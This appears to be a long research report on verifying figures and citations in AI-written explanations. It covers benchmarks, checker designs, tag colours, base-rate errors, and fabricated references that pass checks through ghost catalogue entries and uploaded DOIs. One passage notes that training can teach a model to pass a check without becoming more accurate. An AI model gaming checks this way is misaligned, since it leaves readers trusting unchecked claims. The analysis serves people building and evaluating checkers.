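| FinanceBench | GPT-5.5 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA | All six models | 1,023 | 341 | 0 | 428 | 626 |
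| TAT-DQA | GPT-5.5 | 282 | 28 | 0 | 13 | 80 |

VeriFin accepted no wrong answers on any dataset. This is a strong result for XBRLFiling and TAT-DQA, where it had many chances to accept one. The evidence from FinanceBench is weaker because there were only 89 wrong answers, and a system that accepts about 3% of wrong answers could still accept none of them by chance. Those answers also came from six models responding to the same 67 questions, so they may not be independent.

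VeriFin probably achieves this result because it reaches its own figure separately from the answer. A wrong answer passes only if VeriFin's figure is also wrong and matches it. In PCN, the model chooses both the number and the record, so one misunderstanding can affect both. VeriFin would be vulnerable if the model that plans the check misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the model that answered it.

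On FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, VeriFin rejected about a quarter of the correct answers on which it gave a verdict. In one case, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again. Some other rejections occurred because VeriFin's criteria differed from those that Hall and colleagues used to score the answers.

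This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. Across the three datasets, VeriFin rejected 92 of GPT-5.5's answers, and 71 of them were correct. If a chatbot displayed these verdicts as "contradicted" tags, about three quarters of the tags would be wrong. The share is this high because GPT-5.5 made few errors for VeriFin to catch. VeriFin rejected a smaller share of GPT-5.5's correct answers than of the other models' correct answers.

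The alternative is to have a language model judge each answer. For Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling, such a judge accepted 87 wrong answers and only 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 correct ones. The results were closer for GPT-5.5's answers on TAT-DQA. The judge gave a verdict on every answer and was right 92.1% of the time, while VeriFin abstained on a fifth of the answers and was right on 91.3% of the rest.

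In that test, the judge accepted 31 wrong answers, while VeriFin accepted none but rejected 28 correct ones. VeriFin's advantage depended on abstaining. It rejected only 13 wrong answers, so it must have abstained on at least 18 of the 31 that the judge accepted. An analyst who can look up the undecided figures by hand may prefer VeriFin, but a casual reader may not want to check them.

### How far XBRLFiling favours the method

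Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the totals that companies declare in their filings. VeriFin uses the same declarations as a source of formulas, so it can find a formula for every question. The reference answers also come from those calculations. If a company declared a total in an unusual way, the question, the reference answer and the check would all reflect that.

This overlap makes VeriFin's coverage look better than it would be in ordinary use. Depending on the model, VeriFin gave a verdict on 97% to 100% of the XBRLFiling questions, compared with 49% to 82% for FinanceBench and 62% to 80% for TAT-DQA. The overlap probably also helped it accept more correct answers. It is a weaker explanation for why VeriFin accepted no wrong answers, because it accepted none on TAT-DQA either.

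VeriFin also has some advantage on the other two datasets. Of the 59 entries in its list of standard measures, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. Hall and colleagues kept only numerical questions from TAT-DQA for which they could find a matching filing with XBRL data. VeriFin would probably abstain more often on questions not selected this way.

The reference answers in FinanceBench also need checking. Tesseract Academy found that two files in the benchmark's public release differed in 15 of 51 numerical cases, always by a factor of exactly 100, because one gave percentages and the other gave ratios. An automatic test that used the wrong file could count 1.9% as an error because the reference answer was 0.019.

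### Sending rejected answers back to the model

When VeriFin rejects an answer, the solver can list the filed figures and the formula that conflict with it. Hall and colleagues gave this information to three of the models and asked them to try again. On XBRLFiling, the models corrected 41% to 57% of their wrong answers on the first retry. When given only a general request to revise, they corrected 7% to 26%. The researchers used different sets of answers for the two conditions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

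Necula ran a better-controlled comparison and found no benefit from feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 was equally accurate whether it received an explanation of why its program had failed or just the original request again. But the explanations covered only crashes, forbidden code and badly formatted output, so they could not show that the model had chosen the wrong statistic. VeriFin's feedback, by contrast, can point to the relevant figures and formula.

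Hall and colleagues tested these corrections only on answers they knew were wrong. In ordinary use, a system would also send back correct answers that VeriFin had rejected by mistake, along with a list of supposed conflicts. With a model as accurate as GPT-5.5, most of the rejected answers would be correct. If the model followed the feedback, it could replace a correct figure with a wrong one, which VeriFin would then mark as verified.

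## Checking numbers against text found by search

Many figures in AI explanations, such as the size of a protest or a statistic from a politician's speech, are not in any database that a checker can query. To check one, a system has to search for text and find the figure in it.

### Why prose is harder than a table

Unlike a database record, an article may give a number's year, unit or exact indicator in an earlier sentence or a heading, or leave it out. The table below gives an example of each main difficulty. The first three examples are invented. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) gives the last three as examples of real claims.

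| Difficulty | Claim | What the checker has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A dam cost $2 billion. | An article gives the cost as 115 billion pesos, so the checker needs the exchange rate for the right year. |
| Rounding | An economy grew 6%. | An article says 5.7%, which may be close enough for "6%" but not for "at least 6%". |
| Dates | An economy grew 5.7% in 2024. | A report from January 2025 says 5.6%, an early estimate that the statistics office later revised. |
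| Definitions | Unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, or over 10% counting people who no longer look for work. | Two articles may both write "unemployment" but count different people. |
| Comparisons | A vaccine safety body recorded 20 times more adverse reactions to COVID vaccines than the government regulator. | The checker needs both counts and has to find out whether they cover the same kind of report. |
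| Totals | Discretionary spending rose over 20% in two years without the stimulus, and over 80% with it. | The checker needs spending for both years and the size of the stimulus, possibly from different documents, and has to do the calculation itself. |

### QuanTemp and QuanTemp++

QuanTemp, released in 2024, was the first large benchmark for claims of this kind. According to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Heil and Pramov, 2025), it contains 15,514 English claims from 45 fact-checking organisations. A program selected the claims by using each sentence's grammar to find quantities and dates. Nearly half are statistical, and the rest concern dates, ranges or comparisons.

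Each claim is labelled false (58%), true (19%) or conflicting (23%), based on the fact-checkers' verdicts. "Conflicting", which is different from "unverifiable", covers claims that are partly true or have evidence on both sides, and some with milder ratings such as "mostly true".

The evidence in QuanTemp comes from web searches that exclude fact-checking sites, where a model could read the verdict. But the searches don't exclude pages published after the claim. This makes the test unrealistic, because a checker that sees a claim on the day it appears cannot read a correction published the following month.

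QuanTemp++ has the same claims with new evidence. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, collected it in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 read the claim and the fact-checker's article about it, then wrote up to ten search phrases. One claim was that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by holding a rally in Howrah on April 6. The phrases for it covered the rally, the places where people voted and the "silence period" before voting.
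2. A filter removed repetitive or irrelevant phrases. On average, about seven per claim remained.
3. A search engine looked up each phrase, with a setting that returned only pages from before the claim. The researchers also removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites.

This produced about 165,700 text snippets. The researchers filtered by date again when they tested retrieval, because a snippet collected for a recent claim could turn up in a search about an older one.

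They then compared several ways of searching this collection. ClaimDecomp and PgmFC are existing methods for splitting claims. QGen is a small model the researchers trained to write similar search phrases from the claim alone. A small entailment model gave the verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Search based on | Relevant snippets in top 10 | Relevant snippets in top 100 | Macro-F1 | F1 for "conflicting" |
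|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 32% | 51% | 55.3 | 31.0 |
| ClaimDecomp | 32% | 57% | 56.5 | 35.8 |
| PgmFC | 31% | 52% | 56.6 | 37.2 |
| QGen | 31% | 56% | 57.3 | 37.0 |
| Phrases from the fact-checker's article | 54% | 82% | 58.9 | 50.3 |

The first four methods found about the same share of relevant snippets in the top ten, and splitting helped only slightly in the top 100. The last method did far better, but a working system could not use it because it depends on an article that a fact-checker has not yet written. The comparison also favours it, since the snippets that count as relevant came from searches with those same phrases.

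Splitting claims improved the verdicts a little, and QGen's two-point gain over using the whole claim was statistically significant. Most of the improvement was on conflicting claims, which makes sense because the true and false parts of a claim may need different evidence. However, a version of the entailment model given no evidence scored 47.4 on conflicting claims, better than any of the first four methods. It must have relied on the wording of the claims.

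The search also added little to overall accuracy. Always answering "false" would have been right 57.0% of the time. The model was right 63.2% of the time with no evidence, 66.5% when it searched with the whole claim and 69.7% when it read the fact-checker's own article. Better retrieval could therefore have raised this model's accuracy by only a few more points, though a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

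### The CheckThat! competitions

CheckThat! is an annual series of competitions in automated fact-checking. The 2025 task on numerical claims used QuanTemp for training and added new test claims in English and smaller sets in Spanish and Arabic. Each claim came with the 100 snippets a keyword search ranked highest, and teams could also search the full collection.

The LIS team came first in all three languages, with a macro-F1 of 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.2 in Arabic. The Arabic task was easier because it had no conflicting claims. In English, the second-best team scored 55.7 and the lowest of the ten scored 25.6. LIS was the only team to beat the baseline from the original QuanTemp paper, but V, Setty and colleagues report that its lead was not statistically significant.

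Several systems did worse on the test claims than on the validation claims that their developers had used to compare versions. Heil and Pramov's system scored 57 on the validation claims and 52 on the test claims, and its F1 for true claims fell from 55 to 38. Heil and Pramov suspected that poor evidence was limiting their systems' performance. In one of their experiments, three snippets per question worked no better than one.

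The largest drop was in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The team further trained a Llama model and reported a macro-F1 of 94.5 on validation claims, although their scores for the three labels average only 88.4. The model scored 42.4 on the test claims.

Anik and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned patterns specific to the validation data, or that the test evidence differed. The second explanation seems to account for at least part of the drop. When given full documents, the same Llama model without further training fell from 60.9 to 40, and it could not have overfitted to data it was never trained on. Something in the validation documents probably made the answers easier to find. A buyer should therefore ask for results on claims that the developers did not use to build or choose the system.

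The 2026 task tested whether a system could do better by generating several lines of reasoning and choosing among them. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o mini wrote 20 "reasoning traces" for each training claim, each ending in a verdict. Its settings were varied so that the traces differed. Teams had to train a program to rank the traces, then use the highest-ranked ones to decide the claim's verdict.

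Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, tried two methods. They first trained a language model to score each trace and took the verdict of the best one, which gave a macro-F1 of 59.0 on the English test set. Their second method used a much simpler scoring program, which counted features such as numbers that appeared in the claim but not in the trace. It then added up the scores of the best traces for each verdict, so several moderately good traces could outweigh one excellent trace. This method had a macro-F1 of 58.8 but did better on conflicting claims, with an F1 of 18.0 compared with 12.7.

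These results do not show how much the extra traces helped, because Sinha and Shrestha give no score for a system with only one trace. According to the paper, the first method's language model received the claim and the trace's verdict. If that was the whole input, the model was assessing which verdict sounded plausible without access to the reasoning. Splitting each claim into at most two parts lowered the first method's score from 59.0 to 55.8.

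### What happens when someone changes the number

A checker can score well on a benchmark without comparing the numbers carefully. To test this, Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, took true claims from QuanTemp and made each one false by changing a number. They gave the models the correct evidence, so none of the errors came from the search. The models had to label each claim "true" or "false".

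The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after the researchers trained it on a mixture of original and altered claims.

| Change | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (claim is true) | "3.5%" | 78.1 | 74.7 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Wrong value in words | "3.5%" becomes "thirty-five percent" | 86.1 | 86.1 | 69.6 | 96.3 |
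| Wrong value with "about" | "50 years" becomes "about 5 years" | 92.7 | 92.0 | 85.1 | 95.7 |
| Wrong range | "30 million" becomes "10–15 million" | 93.4 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| Random number | "12 points" becomes "47 points" | 90.1 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Minus sign | "5%" becomes "-5%" | 39.2 | 53.9 | 27.3 | 98.1 |
| Hidden number | "3.5%" becomes "####" | 17.0 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 100.0 |

Before further training, all three models usually missed hidden numbers and missed about half or more of the added minus signs. Averaged over all the altered claims, Qwen3-8B was right 62.8% of the time, 23.6 percentage points lower than on the originals. GPT-5.4 Pro was right 74.0% of the time, 4.2 points lower than on the originals.

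The hidden numbers make these averages look worse than they should. A claim with a missing figure is incomplete, and a careful person might want to answer "can't tell", which was not an option. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would be about 87%. Its score on the true originals was lower than that because it leaned towards answering "false". It correctly rejected 95.3% of the claims that were originally false, but also more than a fifth of the true ones. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and may do better.

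Further training on only unaltered claims made the problem much worse. After Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B this way, it was right on 95.8% of the true originals but caught only 8.7% of the altered versions. They conclude that it had learned to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking the claim against the evidence.

Adding altered claims to the training raised the share the model caught to 97.7%. The smallest version of Qwen3, less than a tenth of the size, caught 88.4% after the same training. The benefit was largest for wrong numbers close to the right ones, which suggests that the models were comparing quantities and not just spotting odd-looking edits. The benefit also extended to Spanish claims, although the researchers trained the model only on English.

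However, the training had to include the right kinds of change. A model trained on every kind except hidden numbers caught only 13.4% of those, while one trained without examples of numbers rewritten in words caught 62.0% of the wrong ones.

The training also caused a new kind of error. Aarnes and Setty tested the model on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. One version supports the claim and the other contradicts it. The original Qwen3-8B judged both versions correctly for 84.3% of the pairs, but the further-trained model did so for only 54.5%. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, and it ignored the words "more than".

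A prompt that warned the model about this mistake recovered only about half of the loss. Training on both datasets worked better, with about 98% accuracy on each. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once and did not test the models on evidence from an imperfect search, on unit conversions, or on calculations with dates.

### What the scores mean for a tag

In the QuanTemp++ tests, systems with macro-F1 scores of 55 to 59 gave the right verdict about two thirds of the time, so a macro-F1 of 59.5 does not mean that 59.5% of the verdicts are right. If a chatbot turned such verdicts directly into tags, about one tag in three would be wrong on claims like these.

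The scores for individual labels are more informative. Heil and Pramov's system had an F1 of 38 for true claims on the test set, which means that most of its "true" verdicts were wrong, that it missed most of the true claims, or both. A reader could not safely treat a "verified" tag from this system as confirmation of a figure.

Aarnes and Setty's results suggest that a stronger model with the right evidence would make a different mistake, which is to reject correct figures. Suppose an explanation contains 100 figures, 10 of them wrong, and GPT-5.4 Pro checks them as accurately as it did in that experiment, leaving aside the hidden numbers. It would tag about 71 figures "verified", and only about one of those would be wrong. It would tag the other 29 "contradicted", but about 20 of those would be correct. The further-trained Qwen3-8B would tag only about six correct figures "contradicted".

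Both estimates assume the search has already found the right passage, so a system that has to find it would probably make more errors. But fact-checkers tend to choose disputed or misleading claims, and many figures in an ordinary AI explanation should be easier to check.

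## Turning verdicts into tags, and how often the tags are wrong

A reader sees a checker's verdict as a tag, either a colour or a short label. Most designs have fewer tags than verdicts, so two different verdicts can look the same. Even a clear tag can mislead a reader who doesn't know how common errors are among the claims being checked.

### Google's double-check for Gemini

In September 2023, Google added a button to its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) that compares an answer with web search results. At the launch, Google told readers that they could click on highlighted phrases to see supporting or contradicting information. A later help page, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, defines three marks:

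- Green: the search found content that is probably similar to the statement.
- Orange: the search found content that is probably different, or it found nothing relevant.
- No highlight: there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

A green highlight links to a page, but not necessarily one that Gemini used for its answer. The check skips tables and code, so a wrong figure in a table looks the same as an opinion that nobody could check.

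By these definitions, neither colour means that a statement is true or false. Shorter descriptions tend to omit this caveat. In May 2025, a Google safety page described the marked statements as "corroborated or contradicted on the web", which leaves out the cases where the search found nothing. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing red as marking dubious claims and green as marking accurate ones. If researchers who design such tools simplify the colours this way, ordinary readers probably do too. According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, readers see the explanation of the colours only if they click "Understand the results".

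It is unclear whether Google still offers the double-check feature. By late October 2026, the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which describes a "Sources" button and doesn't mention the double-check or its colours. In a November 2026 paper, Law and colleagues still describe the double-check as available for certain responses, but their screenshot may be older. With only links to related sources, readers have to compare the response with the sources themselves.

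### Facts & Evidence and TripleCheck

Facts & Evidence, the web-checking tool by Boonsanong and colleagues, colours whole sentences. It finds several web pages for each claim in a sentence and calculates

credibility score = pieces of evidence that support the claims ÷ all pieces of evidence

A sentence is red if its score is below 0.3, orange from 0.3 up to 0.6, and green at 0.6 or above. The whole text also gets a score. A separate panel lists the claims in each sentence and labels each piece of evidence "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant", with a short reason and the type of source. Checking a passage of five to seven sentences takes 30 seconds to a minute.

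Because the score pools the evidence for a sentence, a green sentence can contain an unsupported claim. The first Philippine sentence makes three claims. Suppose the tool finds three pages for each. The six pages for the first two claims support them, agreeing that the economy grew 5.7% and that lower interest rates raised household spending, but no page supports the third claim, that this spending was the main cause of growth. The score is then 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67, so the whole sentence turns green, and only readers who open the panel will see that the third claim is unsupported.

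Red has the opposite problem, because the tool has no mark for "nothing found". A sentence with one claim and three pages scores zero if all three pages contradict the claim, and apparently also if all three are about something else. Boonsanong and colleagues also don't describe a step that sets opinions aside, so an opinion such as "which is welcome news" could turn red too.

González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, keep more of these verdicts apart. They work at the drug company Novo Nordisk and built their system for biomedical answers. It breaks an answer into triples, such as "vitamin B12 deficiency – increases – homocysteine levels", and checks each one against two backends: the documents that the answering system retrieved, and a knowledge graph built from research papers, clinical trials and patents. Each triple gets one of four labels:

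- Fully supported: both backends support it.
- Supported by the knowledge graph only: the claim may well be right, but the retrieved documents don't back it up.
- Supported by the documents only: the claim may be new, or the graph may have a gap.
- Unsupported: neither backend supports it.

A separate flag shows whether the documents or the graph contradict the triple. A claim can therefore carry both a support label and a warning, which shows the reader that the evidence conflicts. Facts & Evidence shows only green when two pages support a claim and one contradicts it.

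The extra labels are useful in practice. González and colleagues tested TripleCheck on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. About 10% of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted had support in the knowledge graph. One was the vitamin B12 claim, which is an established fact even though the abstract doesn't support it. A two-colour design would have marked it as suspect.

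TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact, while a specialised entailment model scored 0.79 on the same claims. Errors in extracting triples can also make a correct claim look unsupported or an incorrect one look supported. One biomedical researcher reviewed 30 examples and liked the detail, but warned that long technical explanations could overwhelm non-specialists.

The table compares the three designs.

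| What the checker found | Google's double-check | Facts & Evidence | TripleCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supporting evidence | Green | Green | One of three support labels |
| Mixed evidence | No published rule | Depends on the share that supports the sentence | Support label plus contradiction flag |
| Only conflicting evidence | Orange | Red | "Unsupported" plus contradiction flag |
| Nothing relevant | Orange | Red | "Unsupported" |
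| No check, or no factual claim | No highlight | No separate mark | No label |

### The cost of one colour for two findings

If a source contradicts a claim, the reader can open the source and compare the two, but if the search found nothing, the reader has to look elsewhere or leave the question undecided.

The two findings also differ in how strongly they suggest an error. In İlter's audit, only about 5% of the references that the searches could not find were fabricated. Contradictions should be a much stronger sign of error. Suppose a checker turns 100 claims orange. It found conflicting evidence for 20 of them, and 80% of those are wrong. It found nothing for the other 80, and 5% of those are wrong.

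| Finding | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Nothing found | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Both, in one colour | 100 | 20 | 20% |

With separate colours, a reader could find 16 errors by looking up 20 claims, whereas with one colour the reader has to look up all 100 claims to find 20 errors. Most of the 100 will turn out to be correct, so the reader may well stop before reaching the contradictions.

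A test of Gemini's double-check had an even worse result for orange highlights. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs, three times each, in June 2024. They ran the double-check on all 231 answers and compared the highlighted statements with fact sheets from a clinical centre. The fact sheets covered 985 of the green highlights and 185 of the orange ones.

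All 185 orange statements about cancer drugs were true, so a reader who took orange to mean "probably wrong" would have wrongly doubted them all. The only four false statements were among the 985 green ones. Sametinger and colleagues doubt that the colours are a good guide to accuracy. Four errors are too few to show how well the double-check catches false statements, and Google has since replaced that version of Gemini several times.

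### How much evidence to demand

Most tags depend on a threshold, the amount of evidence a claim needs to count as verified. A simple threshold is the number of web pages that must support the claim. Suppose a checker reads three pages per claim, and each page independently has a 70% chance of appearing to support a correct claim and a 10% chance of appearing to support a wrong one. The table shows what happens to 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, if the checker tags every claim below the threshold "unverifiable".

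| Supporting pages required | Correct claims tagged "verified" (of 90) | Wrong claims tagged "verified" (of 10) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 87.6 | 2.7 | 90% |
| At least two | 70.6 | 0.3 | 71% |
| All three | 30.9 | 0.01 | 31% |

Each step up removes most of the remaining false acceptances but also takes the tag away from many correct claims. Requiring two models to agree, as Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues did, had the same effect.

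Real pages are less independent than this because news sites reprint each other's stories and many pages copy figures from Wikipedia. If all three pages copied one source, a wrong claim would still pass 10% of the time, the same as when only one page is required. A checker should therefore count separate sources, which is much harder than counting pages.

The effect of a stricter threshold also depends on how claims that miss it are tagged. If they are tagged "unverifiable", as in the table, a stricter threshold lowers coverage. Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers takes this approach, leaving a number unverified unless a record matches it. If they are tagged red instead, coverage stays at 100%, but every correct claim below the threshold becomes a false alarm. In the example, requiring all three pages would turn 59 of the 90 correct claims red.

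Facts & Evidence marks a sentence red when too little of the evidence supports it, so its choice of threshold matters. Its published test used a cut-off of 0.3 with three pieces of evidence, so one supporting page was enough to keep a single-claim sentence from being judged "not factual". But Boonsanong and colleagues also describe the rule as rejecting a sentence if any piece of evidence fails to support it, which would be far stricter. Either way, the test used only one cut-off, so it does not show whether green sentences are more reliable than orange ones.

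A checker can also use two thresholds, one for "verified" and one for "contradicted", and label everything in between "unverifiable". Moving the thresholds further apart reduces both false acceptances and false alarms but leaves more claims undecided. CiteAudit, the reference checker by Shi and colleagues, has no middle label, so it marks even doubtful references as either real or fake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

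On real-world references, CiteAudit caught 444 of 467 fakes (95.1%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references (5.2%). This means 75% of its 593 flags were correct.

That 75% depends on the test set, in which 14% of the references were fake. Suppose instead that 1% are fake, which is within the range of Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimates for research archives. Out of 10,000 references, 100 would then be fake and 9,900 genuine. At the same error rates, CiteAudit would flag

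- 100 × 444 ÷ 467 ≈ 95 fake references
- 9,900 × 149 ÷ 2,889 ≈ 511 genuine references

Only 95 of the 606 flags, or about 16%, would be right. The checker is no worse than before, but there are 99 times as many genuine references as fake ones, so a small error rate on the genuine ones produces most of the flags.

GPTZero caught 338 of the same 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 1,358 of the 2,889 genuine references. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 references were fake, it would flag 72 fake references and 4,654 genuine ones. About 1.5% of its flags would be right, barely better than the 1% expected from picking references at random.

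A flag from either tool is therefore a reason to look up a reference, but it is far too weak as evidence to justify accusing anyone of inventing it. A paper with 50 genuine references would get two or three false flags from CiteAudit on average, and 23 or 24 from GPTZero. CiteAudit's flags would still save an editor work, because looking up all 606 would uncover 95 of the 100 fakes while checking only 6% of the references. CiteAudit would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5.2% to just under 1% for half of its flags to be right.

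If 1% of references were fake, CiteAudit would pass about 9,389 genuine references and 5 fake ones, so about one "verified" tag in 1,900 would be wrong. For GPTZero, it would be about one in 190. A program that approved every reference without checking would be wrong once in 100. CiteAudit cuts that error rate to about a twentieth, while GPTZero only cuts it to about half.

The same comparison applies to the green highlights in Sametinger and colleagues' test. Of the statements highlighted in green, 99.6% were true, but so were 99.7% of all assessed statements across both colours, so a green highlight gave readers no extra reason to trust a statement.

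Fakes are much more common among references that a model writes from memory. In Naboulsi's experiment, more than half of those references were fake. The table shows how the meaning of the tags changes with the share of fakes.

| Share of references that are fake | CiteAudit: flags that are right | GPTZero: flags that are right | CiteAudit: "verified" tags that are wrong | GPTZero: "verified" tags that are wrong |
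|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 14% (the test set) | 75% | 20% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 61% | 4.9% | 34% |

As fakes become more common, a flag is more likely to be right and a "verified" tag is more likely to be wrong. The same tag from the same tool can therefore deserve different amounts of trust in a published article and in a chatbot's answer, and readers can't tell from the screen which row of the table applies.

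These figures all depend on a tool's error rates staying the same from one set of references to another, and GPTZero's did not. GPTZero caught the same share of artificial and real fakes, and Shi and colleagues argue from this that the two are similar. But its false-alarm rate was much lower on the generated set, and at that rate about 4% of its flags would be right instead of 1.5%. When fakes are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most, and a developer can measure it only by testing the tool on genuine references as messy as those it will check.

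### How errors add up over an explanation

A low error rate for each claim can still mean a high risk for a whole explanation. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and getting a "verified" tag anyway. This would happen if, for example, 10% of the claims were wrong and the checker accepted a fifth of those. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among n claims is

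1 − 0.98ⁿ

For 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

| Claims in the explanation | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

To keep the risk below 5% for an explanation with 20 claims, the chance for each claim would have to be about 0.26%, roughly an eighth of the original 2%.

Errors are often not independent, because one bad source can mislead the checker about several claims at once. The average stays at 0.4 false acceptances per 20 claims, but they are concentrated in fewer explanations. If they always came in groups of four, only 10% of explanations would contain any, but each of those would contain four.

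How much one false acceptance matters depends on whether the claims rely on each other. In a list of 20 countries' growth rates, one wrong figure affects only its own entry. In a 20-step explanation where each step relies on the one before, one wrong step can undermine the conclusion, even if the other 19 tags are right.

A stricter threshold reduces this risk too. In the three-page example, an explanation with 20 claims has a 42% chance of at least one false acceptance if one supporting page is enough, and about 5% if the checker requires two. But under the stricter rule, the checker would tag about 6 of the 20 claims "unverifiable", and the reader would have to look those up by hand.

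## How fabricated citations pass automated checks

A checker can follow its rules exactly and still mark a fabricated citation "verified" because its catalogue lists the invented work or a web page repeats the false claim. Often the cause is carelessness, such as authors copying references without opening them. Sometimes people plant false material on purpose. Training can also unintentionally teach a model to pass a check without making the model more accurate.

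### Catalogue entries for works that do not exist

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, builds part of its index from papers' reference lists. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the software extracts each reference from a paper and tries to match it to a document already in the index. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone. Such an entry has "[CITATION]" before its title and no abstract, because Google Scholar has never had the document. Its citation count rises as more papers include the reference.

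Many of these entries are for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as print-only books, but the software treats an invented article the same way. Han, Manoharan and colleagues warn in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that researchers often assume a paper exists if Google Scholar lists it.

Tay traced one invented article that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, a person probably created the reference, perhaps by merging two real papers or misremembering one. The dates are uncertain because the citing journals were of poor quality.

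When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the invented article, it said the article existed, based on the web page of another article that had cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as false, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the question. This was an informal test of a single reference, but the same error can happen with any invented reference that gets copied. Each paper that copies one adds a page that a search can find, and an assistant that treats mentions as proof will then wrongly confirm to the next author that the work exists.

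Comparing every field of the reference does not prevent this, because the catalogue entry is a copy of the reference. CiteAudit, for example, requires all fields to match but consults Google Scholar in its last step, so it could verify an invented article that other papers had cited often enough. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are safer in this respect because, according to Tay, they do not appear to create entries for unmatched references.

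Matching software or a checker that is too lenient can link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title or author. Naboulsi found many of these false matches when measuring how often models invent citations. The first measurement included no further check of references that catalogue lookups had accepted. After a language model with web search rechecked the doubtful ones, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 57% to 74% for post-trained models that had been asked for citations. The 74% figure may be somewhat too high, because the language model sometimes failed to find genuine works.

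### Genuine identifiers for invented articles

An invented article can also have a working DOI of its own. Anyone with a free account can upload to Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and Zenodo registers a DOI for each upload (404 Media, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found 1,655 Zenodo records for articles in two journals that do not exist.

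Brzozowski and Chung had been studying the names that language models give to fictional experts. One 2025 version of Claude, for example, used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers. This was also the most common author name in the Zenodo records, with 77 papers, even though they had searched by journal and not by author. This overlap strongly suggests that someone generated the records with a language model.

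Comparing titles exposes a hijacked identifier, which leads to a different paper. But when someone has uploaded a record for a fabricated citation, the identifier leads to exactly the title and authors in the reference, because the uploader typed them in. A checker that only compares the reference with the record will therefore accept the citation.

The uploads look like deliberate deception. The records give publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, logged 99% of them in March and April 2026. Late registration alone is not suspicious, since authors often deposit old papers, but these journals were invented and none of the records linked to a publisher's version. Two websites under the journals' names publish PDFs and list identification numbers for the journals, and at least one of those numbers belongs to a real Chinese journal. Brzozowski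 and Chung do not identify the uploader.

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar listed none of the 1,655 records, so a checker that relied on it alone would not have accepted them. But any catalogue that imports DataCite's records could add the 1,655 at any time. Semantic Scholar did list two papers by "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models tend to generate, and one of them had a valid DOI.

Some AI-written papers exist, so an existence check correctly passes them. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* describes a search for two stock phrases from older versions of ChatGPT, including "as of my last knowledge update", that found 139 papers whose authors appeared to have used ChatGPT or a similar tool without saying so. Of these, 89 were in journals that the main citation databases don't index, but 19 were in indexed journals. The 47 papers on health and the environment appeared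 at 102 web addresses, so withdrawing the originals would leave many searchable copies.

A safer existence check requires both the document and confirmation from a source with editorial control, such as the publisher's own site or PubMed. The document alone is not enough because the invented journals also supply PDFs. A checker can also look up whether the journal exists and compare the publication date, which the uploader can choose, with the date the agency registered the DOI, which the uploader cannot alter.

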